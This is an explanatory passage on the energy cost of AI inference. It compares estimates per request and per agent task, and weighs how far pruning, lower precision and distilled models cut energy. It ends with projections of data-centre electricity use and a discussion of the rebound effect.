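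The coding-agent figure comes from one analyst, Zeke Hausfather, who worked from personal usage logs and assumed amounts of energy per token. A coding agent calls its model many times, and each call rereads the growing record of the task. Another analyst, Simon Couch, estimates 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens written, 390 per million new tokens read, and 39 per million tokens reread from a stored copy. With Couch's figures, an agent that writes 20,000 tokens, reads 100,000 new ones and rereads 2 million would use 39 + 39 + 78 = 156 watt-hours. No company has disclosed how much energy rereading uses, and Hausfather varies it between 1% and 25% of the energy used to read new tokens. Over that range, the total in this example would vary from 86 to 273 watt-hours.

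### Why older estimates were near 3 watt-hours

An influential 2023 estimate by Alex de Vries put the energy use of a ChatGPT request at about 3 watt-hours. He assumed a model with 175 billion weights running on A100 GPUs. Oviedo and colleagues object that he left out the methods companies use to serve many people at once, above all batching, which processes many requests each time the weights are read.

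On an A100, reading a 16-bit weight takes 210 picojoules and the arithmetic takes 1.4, so a model with 175 billion weights needs about 37 joules per token if it serves one request at a time. A 300-token answer would take 3.1 watt-hours. This matches de Vries's figure only by coincidence, because de Vries worked from hardware specifications and assumptions about use, and a real server also uses energy for other things. If 32 requests share each reading of the weights, the same answer takes 0.12 watt-hours, so batching alone can change the result by a factor of more than 20.

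Measurements differ by a similar factor. The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark that runs one request at a time, measured 1.72 watt-hours per answer for Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Another measurement of the same model at the same precision, under conditions closer to commercial use, gave 0.08 watt-hours. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) explains that running one request at a time leaves the GPU underused and inflates the result.

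Later estimates were also based on newer hardware and smaller models. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated 0.3 watt-hours per answer, assuming about 100 billion active weights on H100 GPUs.

De Vries's 2023 estimate of 3 watt-hours is too high for a short answer today, but it may not have been too high for some chatbots at the time. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times as much energy in May 2024 as in May 2025. That implies about 8 watt-hours in 2024, more than de Vries had estimated for ChatGPT a year earlier.

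### What removing half the weights could save

If the accelerators used half as much energy and nothing else changed, the Gemini prompt would use 0.07 watt-hours less, a direct saving of 29%. Cooling also needs less energy when the machines use less, which would raise the saving to about 32%. If the model also finished in half the time and Google gave the freed machines other work, the ordinary processors and idle machines would use less energy per prompt too, and the saving could approach 50%.

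Removing half the weights does not necessarily halve the accelerators' energy use, because ordinary software still multiplies by the scattered zeros left in their place. The table shows how different savings would change the energy used for the prompt. Its second row uses the 35% saving that Badour and colleagues measured on a single layer with 90% of its weights removed, using software that skips the zeros.

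| Outcome | Accelerators | Whole prompt | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the weights are scattered zeros, and the chip does not skip them | 0.14 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 0% |
| 90% of the weights are scattered zeros, and the software skips them | 0.09 Wh | 0.19 Wh | 20% |
| Accelerators use half the energy, and nothing else changes | 0.07 Wh | 0.17 Wh | 29% |
| Every part uses half the energy | 0.07 Wh | 0.12 Wh | 50% |

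These are calculations, not measurements of Gemini. Removing whole units or layers comes closest to the last two rows. Gemini models are mixtures of experts, so Google would have to remove weights that the model uses for each token, not rarely used experts.

Even then, the accelerators' energy use would probably fall by less than half, because they also spend energy on reading and storing the record of the conversation, moving activations between chips, and staying switched on. The rows also don't account for any loss of quality.

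### Measured energy of pruned models

Measurements of pruned models mostly show that the pattern of zeros matters more than their number. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for OPT-2.7B on a small Nvidia GPU, software for the most finely scattered zeros ran slower than ordinary software, even with most of the weights removed.

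*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of energy-saving methods, found that energy use follows running time much more closely than it follows accuracy. A pruned model that runs no faster therefore probably saves little energy.

*Energy-Aware LLMs* (2025), by contrast, reports that removing between 10% and 50% of a 32-bit model's weights in a scattered pattern improved its energy efficiency by up to 38%. The best combination of quality and energy came from a 16-bit model with two zeros in every four weights. Hardware supports that pattern but usually doesn't support scattered zeros, so the saving from scattered pruning needs another explanation. For example, a pruned model might write shorter answers, which would save energy even if each token used as much as before.

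Removing whole units speeds models up but reduces quality more than removing scattered weights. *NIRVANA* (2025) compares methods that each remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. SparseGPT, which leaves scattered zeros, gave a perplexity of 30 on Wikipedia text and no speedup. Removing whole units gave a large speedup and a perplexity of 49. A third method, which learns where to put two zeros in every four weights, reached a perplexity of 12 but had to train on 2 billion tokens to choose their positions.

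None of these comparisons holds quality constant, and a fair one has to include the energy used by failed attempts. If people retry until they get a correct answer, the energy per correct answer is the energy per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Pruning 70% of Qwen3-8B's weights lowered its score on grade-school maths from 87.6% to 28.1%. Suppose the pruned model used 70% less energy per attempt, a larger saving than any measured here. Each correct answer would then take only 6% less energy than with the full model. With 90% of the weights pruned, the score was 2.4%. Even if each attempt used a tenth of the full model's energy, each correct answer would take nearly four times as much energy as with the full model.

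### Lower precision and completed tasks

Engineers can also keep all the weights and round them to fewer bits. *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026) measured the GPU energy used by ten rounding methods on five models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The best methods stored weights in 8 bits and used as little as a quarter of the energy of the 32-bit originals, with negligible loss of accuracy.

This fourfold saving came from tasks with very short answers. The comparison also favours rounding, because companies usually run models in 16 bits or fewer. If using 16 bits already halved the energy, the remaining saving would be about twofold. Methods that stored weights in 4 bits saved energy less consistently, although they moved less data. Basta attributes this to the extra work of unpacking the numbers on chips with little support for 4-bit arithmetic.

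Oviedo and colleagues cite Nvidia data on high-volume serving with H100s, in which 8-bit models produce 1.4 to 2.4 times as many tokens per second as 16-bit ones. At the same power, that means 29% to 58% less energy per token.

A saving in energy per token can disappear when energy is measured per completed task. In *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 29 coding and data-analysis tasks to agents running on 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the same models. They measured GPU and CPU energy and checked automatically whether each attempt succeeded. They divided the energy of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes.

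The 4-bit version of the study's main model took up 43% less memory but used only 6% to 16% less energy per token on average. On some tasks it used more energy per completed task than the 8-bit version. The median increase was 66%, and in the worst case the 4-bit version used 3.5 times as much.

One task, a database query that summarizes sales by type of customer, shows how this happens. Both versions succeeded in all ten attempts. The 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token but wrote 59% more tokens, and the energy outside the model calls grew a little less than the energy inside them, by a factor of 0.94. The combined effect was

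0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 = 1.29,

or 29% more energy. In other tasks, the 4-bit version made badly formed requests to its tools, reran tests that had already passed, or gave wrong answers. The unrounded 16-bit model was never clearly cheaper than both rounded ones, so the results support choosing the precision for each kind of task rather than avoiding rounding.

A measurement of energy per token would also miss the cost of the loops that pruned reasoning models fall into.

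### Smaller and distilled models

A smaller model has fewer weights, stored in full tables, so it saves energy on ordinary hardware. Oviedo and colleagues cite another researcher's measurements, in which a 300-token answer took 0.35 watt-hours from Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights and 0.08 from the version with 70 billion. The larger model has 5.8 times as many weights and used 4.4 times as much energy. It also gives better answers, so not all of the extra energy is wasted.

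Distillation tries to keep the quality of the large model by training a small one on its outputs. The authors of one comparison found that this worked only in part. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives these energy figures and quality scores:

| Weights | Energy per token | Quality with ordinary fine-tuning | Quality with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.27 J | not compared here | 0.70 |
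| 7 billion | 0.68 J | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 13 billion | 1.44 J | 0.99 | not compared here |

The 7-billion-parameter model used about half as much energy per token as the 13-billion one, but distillation did not bring it up to the larger model's quality. Even if a user would accept the lower quality, distillation reduces total energy use only if the smaller model saves more energy than distillation used. The smaller model saves 0.76 joules per token, so offsetting each kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) of extra training takes about 4.7 million tokens, which a popular chatbot would produce quickly.

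Other comparisons are more favourable to smaller models. Oviedo and colleagues cite reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion weights, distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, that perform about as well as models three to five times their size. But some of these gains come from writing longer answers, and a model with a fifth of the weights saves no energy if it writes five times as many tokens.

The largest example of energy use falling while quality rose comes from Google's records. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 in the 33-fold drop in energy per answer to model improvements, and a factor of 1.4 to busier machines. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, write that the answers also improved over the same year. They attribute the savings to mixtures of experts, distillation and lower precision, among other changes.

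This is strong evidence that the 2024 service used far more energy than its answers required. It is weaker evidence about redundant weights, because Google did not publish how much each change contributed. Google's way of calculating the median could also exaggerate the drop. If a small model's share of prompts grows from 45% to 55%, the median jumps from the larger model's energy use to the smaller one's, although most prompts still go to the same model as before.

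Some energy savings do not involve the weights. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung and Liu, 2025) measured 40 model architectures and found that better serving settings sometimes cut energy use by more than 40% without changing what the model computes. That is more than the 29% saved by halving the accelerators' energy in Google's example.

### The world's data centres

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The agency's newer *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that all data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, as reported by Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

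Emissions will depend on how the local grid generates electricity as well as on how much data centres use. The agency expects natural gas to supply about 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States by 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the energy for AI data centres in China. It expects renewable sources to supply about 70% in the European Union. The earlier IEA report projects that data-centre emissions will reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the emissions from electricity generation worldwide.

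Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026. Servers built for AI would use 31% of that, or about 175 terawatt-hours, which is roughly half a percent of the world's electricity.

Short chat answers are a tiny part of even that amount. A billion answers a day at 0.34 watt-hours each would use about 0.12 terawatt-hours a year. Agents could use far more. If a billion people each gave a coding agent ten tasks a day, the agents would draw about 63 gigawatts, close to the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi presents this as an illustration of scale, not a forecast.

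Nobody can calculate how much of the 175 terawatt-hours is due to redundant weights. The total covers training, experiments, image and video generation, and systems that recommend products or posts, and companies do not publish how much energy each uses. They also rarely publish how many weights their models use per token. Even with complete records, the answer would depend on how researchers test for redundancy.

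If engineers could halve the accelerator energy of every AI server without losing quality, and the savings matched the 29% for a Gemini prompt, they would save about 51 terawatt-hours, or 9% of all data-centre electricity in 2026. Removing weights would save almost nothing if they were scattered zeros on ordinary hardware. Neither figure is an estimate of the real savings, and the first assumes that all AI servers divide their energy as Google's did for text prompts in 2025.

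### The rebound effect

Using less energy per answer may also fail to reduce total energy use, because cheaper answers lead people to ask for more of them. Economists call this the rebound effect. If each answer takes 29% less energy, total energy use falls only if the number of answers grows by less than about 41%, since 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 1.

Recent trends are consistent with a rebound. The IEA reports that the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. Large developers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue in the past year. Many people also moved to reasoning models, video generation and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a short answer.

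These trends do not prove that efficiency caused the growth, because models also became more capable. People might have used them more even if each answer still took as much energy as before. Electricity is also too small a part of an answer's cost to change how people behave. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, saving 0.07 watt-hours saves about a thousandth of a cent. Any rebound would come mainly from the expensive chips that a smaller model frees for other work.

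Oviedo and colleagues expect efficiency gains to slow the growth in total energy use, though not necessarily to reduce it. They calculate that a billion short answers a day would take 0.7 gigawatt-hours. If a tenth of the answers were long, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, but likely improvements in models, software and hardware would bring it down to 0.8.

They also point to past forecasts that proved too high. According to a 1999 forecast, the internet could use half of US electricity by 2010, but data centres peaked at about 2%. A 2015 forecast put data centre use at 8,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, while the newer estimates they cite range from 600 to 800. The second example is now less reassuring, because the latest projection of about 1,000 terawatt-hours is above that range, though still far below 8,000.

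The chip shortage makes a rebound more likely in the next few years. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least through the end of 2027. While companies have more requests than their chips can handle, they will probably use any freed chip to answer more requests, so pruning a model would do more to increase the number of answers than to cut the electricity bill. If demand stopped growing faster than the supply of chips, pruning could let a company run fewer machines.
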